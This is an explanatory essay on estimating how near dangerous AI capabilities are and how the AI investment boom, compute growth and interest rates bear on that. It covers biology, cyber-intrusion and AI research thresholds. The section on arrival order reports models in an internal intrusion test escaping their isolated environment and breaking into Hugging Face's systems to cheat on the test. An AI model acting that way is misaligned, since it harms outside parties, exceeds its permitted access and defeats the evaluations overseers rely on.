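# How the AI investment boom affects judgements of risk, and how to tell how close dangerous capabilities are

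## What does it mean to say that a dangerous capability is close?

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could enable or cause large-scale harm, such as giving substantial help with making a biological weapon. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023, several of them have published policies that set out which capabilities worry them and what they will do if a model has one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. Most of these policies are voluntary.

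The policies rest on capability thresholds and capability evaluations. A capability threshold is a level of a dangerous capability, fixed in advance, at which a company promises to strengthen its safeguards or halt. Such a promise is called an if-then commitment. A capability evaluation tests what a system can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. A model that knows how to rescue a failed laboratory procedure but declines to explain it still has the capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, shows how much refusals can affect a score. On 60 questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, below the expert mark of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a right answer, which gives an upper bound, the score was 90%.

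Developers watch three fields above all, and each has its own kind of threshold and its own kind of test.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at AI that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model has to find and fix realistic mistakes that working biologists planted in 52 laboratory procedures they had written down from their own practice. Astra scored 48%, above OpenAI's warning mark of 36.4%, which was the score of a strong performer among twelve experts with doctorates.

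OpenAI's upper threshold for computer intrusion, "Critical", covers a model that can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them with no human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's staff gave Astra a goal and the source code of a widely used browser, then supervised it for safety without offering any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra could break into a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it could break into the official release.

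Unlike the other dangerous capabilities, automated AI research has no obvious victim. It is a concern because faster AI research could bring on all the others very quickly. Anthropic counts its threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly trace back to automated research. OpenAI tests for a more modest ability, using 41 real bugs from its own experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78% of them, which was below OpenAI's warning mark.

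So the question "How close is AI to being dangerous?" has no single answer, even for one model. OpenAI judged Astra to be at Critical in computer intrusion, at the lower level, "High", in biology, and below High in AI self-improvement. A system can also cross a dangerous line while its abilities are very uneven, so this question differs from asking when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. In November 2026, two months after Astra's release, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of multi-hour research jobs unaided but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

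### Three unknowns

Any claim about how close a dangerous capability is depends on three estimates: how capable the best model is today, what level of capability would be dangerous, and how fast the gap between them is closing.

Tests tend to understate what models can already do. A model's score depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to bring out its best performance, and other testers may get better results. OpenAI therefore describes its own results as a lower bound. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately capped the amount of text a model could work through on each task, to keep results comparable over time. Without the cap, the models succeeded so often that the measure stopped working. The best model may also be one that outsiders have never seen. METR,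 a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its published list is not a complete record of the most capable models.

The dangerous level is even harder to pin down, partly because the term can mean either the threshold in a company's policy or the actual point at which a catastrophe becomes feasible. The policy threshold is only a stand-in for that point, and can itself be vague. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. Its policy's change log records that it clarified its AI research threshold in April and revised one of its biological thresholds in May (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's Critical level depends on what counts as "many" systems and how "hardened" they must be. OpenAI's own experts watched Astra break into a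 hardened browser and a hardened operating system, while Irregular, an outside security firm, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its tests.

AI research is another example. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's High level for AI research is equivalent to giving each of the company's researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI released Astra as a model below that level. Three days later, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two statements are compatible, but the difference between a good intern and a good mid-career engineer is a matter of judgement, and whether a model reaches the High level depends on that judgement.

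The speed of AI progress is usually measured by growth in the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the time horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and every 131 days since 2023. These figures come mostly from software tasks, and other abilities may not improve at the same pace.

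### How the doubts combine

An illustrative example, with invented levels, shows what happens when the three estimates meet. Suppose the dangerous level is 16 times the present one. Sixteen is two multiplied by itself four times, so four doublings remain. At seven months each they take 28 months, and at four months each they take 16. In general:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level ÷ present level)

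If the dangerous threshold is four times higher than anyone thought, the gap grows by two doublings and the answers become 42 and 24 months. The threshold could just as easily be lower than thought. If the threshold estimate is off by up to a factor of four in either direction, and the test results for the present model are off by up to a factor of two in either direction, the true gap could be anything from 2 times to 128 times.

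| True gap | Doublings left | Months, at 4 per doubling | Months, at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 16 times | 4 | 16 | 28 |
| 64 times | 6 | 24 | 42 |
| 128 times | 7 | 28 | 49 |

Each of these doubts is modest, yet together they put the date anywhere from four months to just over four years away. The extremes occur only if every error points the same way. Taking just the lowest and highest values of each estimate gives eight combinations, and half of them fall between 12 and 28 months, which is still a wide range for anyone who has to plan. A timeline, meaning a forecast of when a capability will arrive, is therefore better stated as a spread of probabilities than as a year.

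The formula also shows that which uncertainty matters most depends on the size of the gap. An error about the current level or the threshold adds or removes a fixed number of doublings. Misjudging the threshold by a factor of four, for example, shifts the estimate by 8 months if the doubling time is four months, or 14 if it is seven, however large the gap is. An error about speed multiplies the whole wait, so speed deserves the most attention when the gap is large. When only one doubling remains, the choice between the two doubling times changes the estimate by just three months, and the position of the threshold matters much more.

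The example depends on two assumptions, and both are doubtful. The first is that the pace of progress is steady. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for computer-intrusion tasks fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and the next two models it reported on did better than either trend predicted. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

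The example also needs a scale on which "twice as capable" means something. Task length roughly provides one, but most biological tests do not. For instance, OpenAI uses a test of predicting how well altered viral shells will package as a rough proxy for biological design skill. Astra scored 0.528 on this test, which looks close to the provisional danger mark of 0.600, but its predecessor had scored 0.529. Because the scores show no visible progress between the two models, they cannot be used to estimate when a model will reach the mark.

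### Four things that "arrival" can mean

A forecast of when a dangerous capability will arrive, however accurate, is ambiguous unless "arrive" is defined. The capability might be said to arrive when a capable model exists inside a company, when the company releases it, when cheap or downloadable models match it, or when someone uses it to do harm.

Astra illustrates the first two moments. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out Critical ability in a model it had not yet released. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. It released Astra two days later, at first giving only a limited group access to the most advanced intrusion abilities. Anyone who dated the capability by the model's release was therefore at least 27 days late. Even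 with access to the model, OpenAI took more than three weeks to go from being unable to rule out the capability to concluding that the model had it.

For automated AI research, the moment that matters is when a capable model first exists inside the company, because it would do its work there and would never need to be sold. A bank or a hospital worried about ordinary criminals may care more about when the capability reaches cheap and downloadable models. A developer can turn away a suspicious customer or withdraw a service, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Theft could make the capability spread sooner, which is why Anthropic's thresholds call for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

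The four moments can come out of order. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal intrusion test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. (Astra was not involved.) The testing itself caused the harm, before any question of misuse by a customer arose.

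### From capability to harm

A dangerous capability leads to harm only if an actor has a motive and an opportunity to use it, and defences are too weak to stop them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor as a gate, and the money, skill, materials and access needed to reach it as the rungs of a ladder. AI can supply some of what an actor lacks, so the same model may make a harm feasible for a well-equipped laboratory while leaving a novice far from able to cause it.

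In biology, the measure that matters is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the other resources they have. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 people, AI made no significant difference to whether they completed the multi-stage work. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, though it does show that a good plan and a finished product are separate steps. Expert researchers, by contrast, reported in August 2026 that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300 of them, and recovered 16 that worked. They needed specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive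 laboratory screening.

Computer intrusion faces fewer physical obstacles, so preventing it depends more on defences. AISI's most demanding exercises use small, undefended networks that the attacker can already access. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one completed one of these exercises in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI states that such results do not show how a model would perform against a defended system in the real world. Defenders also have AI, which Hugging Face used after the July break-in to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

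The actor need not be a person, either. OpenAI now plans for serious harm from intrusion both by malicious people who use the model and by a model that takes unauthorised actions of its own. In the Hugging Face case, no one wanted to attack anybody, and the goal of the intrusion was a better test score.

A capability can therefore exist for a long time without causing a disaster, so the lack of a disaster so far is poor evidence that the capability is far away.

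This raises two questions. The first is how the investment affects our judgement. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. This capital spending (money spent on long-lived assets) buys compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and may change how fast the gap closes. Outsiders may also read the spending as a sign of what is coming, and the people who best know the present level have a financial stake in what everyone else believes about it. The second question is what to do when nobody knows the date. Protective measures have a lead time, the period between deciding to adopt them and the day they work, and it may be longer than the warning. Bengio and colleagues call this difficulty an "evidence dilemma" because governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they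 wait for conclusive data.

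## How does investment speed up AI progress?

Investment speeds up AI progress mainly by buying compute. Developers use the compute to train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers, whose payments help fund further investment. Chips and methods also improve from year to year, so AI would keep advancing even if spending stopped growing. How much a financial crash would slow progress depends on how much of the present pace comes from rising budgets.

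### How much companies are spending

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiled that total from the companies' quarterly results. The four expect to spend $720–740 billion in all of 2026. Amazon has told investors to expect "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet has told them to expect a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely that year.

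Other totals cover different companies. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) adds Oracle and SpaceX and puts the six companies' spending at an annual rate of $1 trillion. The market research firm TrendForce, which leaves out SpaceX but includes four Chinese companies, expects its nine firms to spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. All these totals include some non-AI spending, because companies report everything they build. Amazon's cloud division, for instance, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending in the third quarter.

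Estimates of AI investment as a share of US GDP vary for similar reasons. Official statistics do not separate AI from other computing. Klein used them to add up business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings, which came to 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter, about double the 2009–2024 average of 1.3%. Goldman Sachs, which tries to count AI alone, forecasts 1.8% for 2026, 2.5% for 2027 and 2.8% for 2028, according to Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026). Goldman estimates that investment in earlier technologies of similar reach peaked at 2–5% of GDP, so by that measure the boom is large but not unprecedented.

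Apart from its effect on the pace of progress, investment may also be evidence of how near powerful AI is. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest this in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, where they call investment an informed bet.

### From money to capability

The first step is turning money into working chips. About 65% of Alphabet's technical spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, and the rest went on data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from companies like Alphabet, so they pay for it as a running cost, while the companies that own the equipment pay for it as capital spending.

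Developers then use some of the compute to train new models. More compute allows a larger model and more training data, which Bengio and colleagues link to better performance on many kinds of task. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

However, the training run that produces a released model accounts for only a small part of research spending. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on final runs. The share was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. A bigger budget therefore pays for more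 experiments as well as bigger models, and lets researchers test ideas on models large enough for the benefits to show.

Compute also matters after training. A model that can work longer on a problem often does better, which is why AISI had to limit how much text the models it tested could use.

Frontier developers' compute bills have been growing faster than the industry's capital spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's bill has grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. The two companies could outgrow the industry because they started with a small share of its compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that they used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their compute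 each year while the world's supply tripled, their share would rise from 20% to about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the supply, and fourfold growth would require the world's AI capital spending to more than double every year.

### What would continue on a flat budget

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model has risen 3.5-fold a year, and that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute. Higher spending therefore explains about three-quarters of that growth, measured in doublings, and better chips explain the rest.

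A third factor is software progress, meaning better algorithms and data that reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Estimates of its speed vary widely. Bengio and colleagues give a range of two to six times a year. In a newsletter on the subject, Epoch AI offers a best guess of ten times, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between two and fifty. *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrives at about three times a year by taking falling AI prices and removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. With that last figure, a year's growth in "effective compute", which combines all three factors, is:

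3.5 (spending) × 1.49 (chips) × 3 (software) ≈ 15.6

Effective compute doubles 4.0 times a year, with spending contributing 1.8 of those doublings, chips 0.6 and software 1.6. If spending stayed flat, chips and software would still contribute 2.2 doublings, a little over half the total, and effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year.

| Assumed software gain per year | Doublings a year now | Doublings a year on a flat budget | Months needed to match a year of present progress |
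|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.4 | 1.6 | 26 |
| 3 times | 4.0 | 2.2 | 22 |
| 10 times | 5.7 | 3.9 | 18 |
| 3 times, half of it dependent on growing budgets | 4.0 | 1.4 | 35 |

The last row allows for the possibility that software progress itself needs ever more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing known improvements from a small language model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but the improvements they tested together accounted for less than a tenfold gain at small scale. They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced, and found that its advantage grew with the amount of compute. They estimate that two changes whose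 benefits grow with scale account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may therefore come from using a few existing ideas with more compute.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models and extrapolated to runs about 100,000 times larger. They also did not test improvements in data or in the later stages of training, which have produced much of the recent progress. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. The pace also changed when developers introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Since September 2024 the best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this feature. The flat-budget share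 is probably nearer the middle rows of the table than the last row, but nobody has measured it directly.

If capability progress slows in proportion to effective compute, the 16-month wait in the previous section's example would lengthen to about 29 months in the central case, which assumes a threefold software gain.

### Why old capabilities keep getting cheaper

Reaching a new level of capability takes large budgets, but the price of that capability then falls quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that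 score for 0.04 cents a question.

The 13-fold figure averages a decline that slows over time. The cost of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up. Some of the fall therefore comes from pricing rather than technology, which helps explain why the 13-fold figure is so much higher than the threefold software gain used above.

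Buyers may also save less than the benchmarks suggest. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices adjusted for model quality fell by about half each year, but that the cost of a completed task stopped falling. Models had begun to generate enough extra text per task to offset the lower prices.

Even so, investment affects when a dangerous capability first appears more than how soon it becomes affordable. If the model use needed for an attack cost $100,000 today, it would cost about $7,700 a year from now at the average rate of decline, or $21,000 at the slower rate. A crash would not reverse the part of that decline due to technical improvements.

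### Delays and bottlenecks

Investment takes time to affect what models can do. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Installing the chips takes weeks or months after delivery, and a training run can then take most of a year. Money that a company commits to a new site in late 2026 may therefore not affect a released model until well into 2029, but chips for an existing building can have an effect within months. The models of 2027 will depend largely on sites that companies started in 2024 and 2025, and most of the effect of 2026's record spending is still to come.

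Shortages can weaken the link further. When suppliers cannot make more of something, extra money mostly raises its price. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting a chip for an hour had risen about 30% that year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* traced the limit on AI chip production in 2025 to high-speed memory and to packaging, the step that joins memory to processors, rather than to the supply of processors themselves. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Electricity is another constraint, and Anthropic's share prospectus, which Klein quotes, describes deals for dedicated power stations.

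In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. If that is right, an extra billion dollars now speeds up progress less than the flat-budget example implies, and a modest cut in funding would slow it less.

One source of growth in training compute is also running out, for reasons unrelated to funding. Developers have made training runs about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to these longer runs. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense because newer chips and methods overtake them, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. They will then have to use more chips at once to keep compute growing at the same rate.

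### Could AI research loosen the link to money?

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI, so a developer may be able to make faster progress without a matching increase in budget. How much faster depends on whether ideas or experiments are in shorter supply.

METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI was responsible for 80% of the gain. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. As AI made its researchers more productive, Tadepalli argues, Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments, and that compute deserves some of the credit. The argument uses a simple model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

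software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes a company's research staff four times as productive. With the same compute, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. To get the full fourfold speedup, the company also has to quadruple its compute. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli maintains that the main result does not depend on them.

Some researchers expect a stronger effect, in which each improvement makes AI a better researcher and so speeds up the next. Without more chips, progress would accelerate this way only if software efficiency more than doubled each time research effort doubled. If it less than doubled, progress would slow down. Epoch AI's newsletter reports that existing estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. A University of Chicago team's review, published by Epoch AI, favours the slower outcome because the most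 important past algorithmic advances took large amounts of compute to develop and confirm.

Investors are partly paying for the possibility that AI will improve itself. *AI's race to transform the world before the money runs out* (Eisenhammer, 2026) quotes Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer at Google DeepMind, calling self-improving AI a "key part of the investment thesis". If self-improvement works, progress will depend less on continued investment than it does today.

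### If funding levels off or collapses

The funding is vulnerable because developers have spent more than they earned. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's costs for 2025 were about $9.7 billion, more than twice its revenue of $4.5 billion. Eisenhammer reports that the company's share prospectus sets out $518 billion of spending in coming years, more than 100 times its 2025 revenue.

Revenue has also been growing quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. The two companies' figures are hard to compare because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI booked only 20% of its own before 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip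 Users Documentation*. Counting these sales in full raises a developer's reported revenue but doesn't give it more cash to spend on chips.

Over the past year, the four largest companies building data centres had $62 billion left after running costs and capital spending, 70% less than the year before. Eisenhammer cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the US AI sector would need about $3.55 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to earn a 10% return. Van Nieuwerburgh also warns that, because much of the money is borrowed, a modest fall in demand could cause much larger losses.

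Clark Center Forum's article also raises concerns about overvaluation and circular financing. In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. The supplier's sales then look like independent demand, even though it funded some of them itself. If one company in the circle runs short of money, the others lose both a customer and an investment.

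If investment levelled off, progress would slow only gradually, because companies would still be adding chips every year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so companies added two units for every one they had at the start of the year. If they then spent the same amount on chips that provided 1.49 times as much compute for the money, they would add about three more units and double the stock. Another year of the same spending and the same improvement in chips would increase it by about 74%.

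A crash in AI investment would slow progress more, because a developer short of cash would probably cut the research that produces more capable models before it cut the services that bring in revenue. Research is also the larger compute expense. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on running models for customers.

Yet even a severe crash might not stop progress. In the flat-budget example, halving every training budget removes one doubling of effective compute, while better chips and software add 2.2 doublings over the year. Budgets would have to fall by more than three-quarters in a single year to cancel those gains. A smaller fall might be enough, because chipmakers pay for better chips out of their sales, which a deep slump would also reduce. On the other hand, installed chips would keep working under new owners, much as trains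 kept running after the Panic of 1873 bankrupted the railway barons, and the surviving developers could probably rent the chips cheaply.

An investment crash would delay distant capabilities more than near ones. A developer may already have the compute for a capability it would reach within a year, so a crash might hardly delay it. But if budgets halved and then stayed flat, a capability four years away at today's pace would take nearly eight years.

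## Does heavy investment show that powerful AI is near?

Heavy investment is good evidence that companies expect AI to earn a lot of money. It is weaker evidence that AGI is near, because companies have several other reasons to spend. Bond and share prices reflect the views of a much wider group of investors, but they are also hard to interpret.

### The case for treating investment as a forecast

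A company can lose billions if it builds data centres and the customers don't come, while a commentator who wrongly predicts AGI loses little. Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, say such companies have "skin in the game". The companies also have private knowledge, since developers test their models before release and cloud companies know how much compute their customers have ordered.

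The present AI boom is far larger than any earlier one. In the 1980s, companies and governments invested in expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules. Sarma and colleagues note that the most ambitious project of that period, a database of everyday knowledge called Cyc, received roughly $500 million over a decade. At their 2026 rate, the four largest spenders invest that amount about every six hours, though not all of it in AI.

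In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle must believe about productivity for the last dollar of their capital spending to break even. They expect this spending to be seven times as high in 2027 as it was in 2022. In their model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises with productivity, and the planned increase makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector has jumped about 2.7-fold.

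A jump of that size would add about 5 percentage points to US economic growth between now and 2030. This is far more than some economists expect from AI, but it does not require machines that can do most jobs. Wachter and Wachter also model further jumps, which could raise the gain to as much as 58 points. However, they base those jumps on industry forecasts and the history of other technologies, so the spending supports only the smaller figure.

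### Other reasons to spend

The reliance on industry forecasts illustrates one of three objections that Sarma and colleagues raise to their own argument. They point out that the companies that invest most are often the ones that make the boldest predictions, so the spending does not independently confirm the predictions. The companies' plans also depend on each other. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use a combined seven gigawatts of Amazon's chips, so Amazon's spending partly reflects what those two developers expect.

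Companies may also spend because they fear a rival. A company worth $3 trillion that saw a 5% chance of a competitor's AI destroying its business would face an expected loss of $150 billion. It could justify spending nearly that much on protection, even while believing that the loss probably wouldn't happen.

The third objection is that a few very large companies control much of the capital and have few other investments that look as attractive. This was more convincing when they could pay for AI out of spare cash, because a company that only needs somewhere to put its money would not have to raise a lot more. Oracle's forecast capital spending for 2026 is $65 billion, almost as much as its annual revenue of $67 billion, and in February it launched a $50 billion financing programme.

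Ordinary products could also justify much of the spending. OpenAI and Anthropic already earn tens of billions of dollars a year from models that do not yet do most work as well as people. But the longer-term plans are harder to explain this way. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the US AI sector would need $3.55 trillion in annual revenue by 2032, which is about 11% of projected US GDP for 2027. Sales on that scale would probably require AI to take over a good deal of paid work, although investors may be wrong to expect them.

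How much the spending should change anyone's mind depends on how likely companies would be to spend this much even if AGI were not near. Take someone who sees a 20% chance of AGI within five years and is sure that companies would spend this much if it were coming. If they think there was only a 10% chance of such spending without AGI on the way, the spending should raise their estimate to 71%. If they put that chance at 60%, their estimate should rise only to 29%. Competition, market structure and ordinary profits all make the 60% figure more realistic.

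Investors also decide what to fund based on expected profit rather than danger. A developer would earn nothing from a model's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, so spending is weak evidence of when that ability will arrive. It is better evidence of when AI research will be automated, because investors are deliberately paying for that.

### What interest rates might reveal

Government bonds offer a test that does not depend on the AI industry's plans. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed it in an online essay in January 2023 and developed it later that year in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. They define transformative AI as AI that either pushes world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction, which is a more extreme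 outcome than AGI as defined here.

The argument starts from a lender's choice. Someone who lends a dollar for a year gives up what it buys now in return for 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the real interest rate. Three things make the later money less valuable: impatience, the chance that nobody will be alive to spend it, and the prospect of being richer by then, since an extra dollar matters less to a rich person. People are just willing to lend when:

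value of a dollar now = (1 + r) × (1 − ρ) × (1 − δ) × value of a dollar next year

Here ρ is time preference, or impatience, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. If people expect their consumption to grow at a rate g, an extra dollar next year is worth less to them by a proportion of about g/σ. The term σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption from one year to another. When these quantities are small, the condition simplifies to:

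r ≈ ρ + δ + g/σ

With time preference of 1%, growth of 2%, σ equal to 1 and no extinction risk, the real rate is 3%. A 10% risk of extinction over ten years, spread evenly, is a risk of about 1.05% a year, because 0.9895^10 is about 0.9. Adding this risk raises the real rate to about 4%. If there were no extinction risk but people were certain of 30% growth, the rate would be 31%.

Extreme growth affects lenders in much the same way as extinction, because a dollar repaid amid vast abundance is worth almost nothing to them. In the model that Chow and colleagues use, the rise in the real rate is therefore close to the average yearly chance that transformative AI arrives, whether it goes well or badly. They assume a 15% chance that it causes extinction, and obtain these results for the 30-year rate:

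| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The actual US 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and real rates in the data they examined had never exceeded 5%. They concluded that investors saw very little chance of transformative AI within ten years, and not a particularly high chance within 30 to 50 years.

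In March, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were still not showing up in interest rates. In May, Sumner noted in *Basil Halperin on eclectically optimal policy* (2026) that extremely high rates had yet to appear.

There is reasonable historical evidence that the rule holds for growth, but little that it holds for extinction. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds have tended to come before faster growth, though the data cover only a few decades and include no growth close to 30%. For extinction, Chow and colleagues rely on how individuals respond to their own risk of death. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment increased their life expectancy.

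### Can believers profit from the trade?

Interest rates reflect what investors believe only if investors act on those beliefs. One objection is that people who expect transformative AI soon have little reason to bet on it, because they couldn't collect their winnings if it killed everyone and would hardly need them if it made everyone rich.

Chow and colleagues reply that the bet would pay off as soon as other investors changed their minds, which could happen years before the AI arrived. If long-term rates rose by three percentage points, a fund holding long-dated inflation-linked US bonds would lose about 60% of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would make a large profit. The bet would fail if AI arrived too suddenly for markets to adjust.

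They add that people who believe powerful AI is near could borrow and spend now, which makes sense even if markets never adjust. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction next year and borrows $10 at a zero real interest rate expects to repay $5 on average.

Some commenters on the essay doubted that this would be enough to move the market. A bet on long-term rates can lose money for years before it pays, and one commenter imagined an investor who finally makes a fortune but has only three years of normal life left. Another wrote that the trading firm Jane Street does not make interest-rate bets that could last several years. A third argued that most traders have never estimated the chance of transformative AI, so prices cannot reflect their estimates.

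The reply about borrowing works for an individual, but it does little to defend interest rates as evidence of how near transformative AI is. Few people can borrow large sums at close to the government's rate, so even many believers would barely affect that rate. Low rates show that the people who control large sums are not betting heavily on transformative AI, but they are much weaker evidence of what the best-informed people think.

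### Could AI bring growth without high rates?

Even if investors do expect AI to speed up growth, rates may stay low because the growth is uncertain. People save more when they fear that the future could turn out badly, and this extra saving pushes rates down. In their paper, Chow and colleagues show that under standard assumptions uncertainty subtracts a term from the rule:

r ≈ ρ + δ + g/σ − (variance of growth)/(2σ²)

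When σ is 1, a standard deviation of 14 percentage points in growth cancels one percentage point of expected growth. Similarly, in Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-term growth is about 7% a year, but the risk is so great that the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point.

Interest rates also depend on who receives the gains from AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth jumps from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In it, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. People who hold safe bonds may miss those gains and see the value of their own work fall, so they still want to save.

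Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that rich people influence asset prices most and would want to spend some of their future wealth early, which would push interest rates up. But that reply is weaker if the people who gain most from AI are not the ones whose saving sets bond prices.

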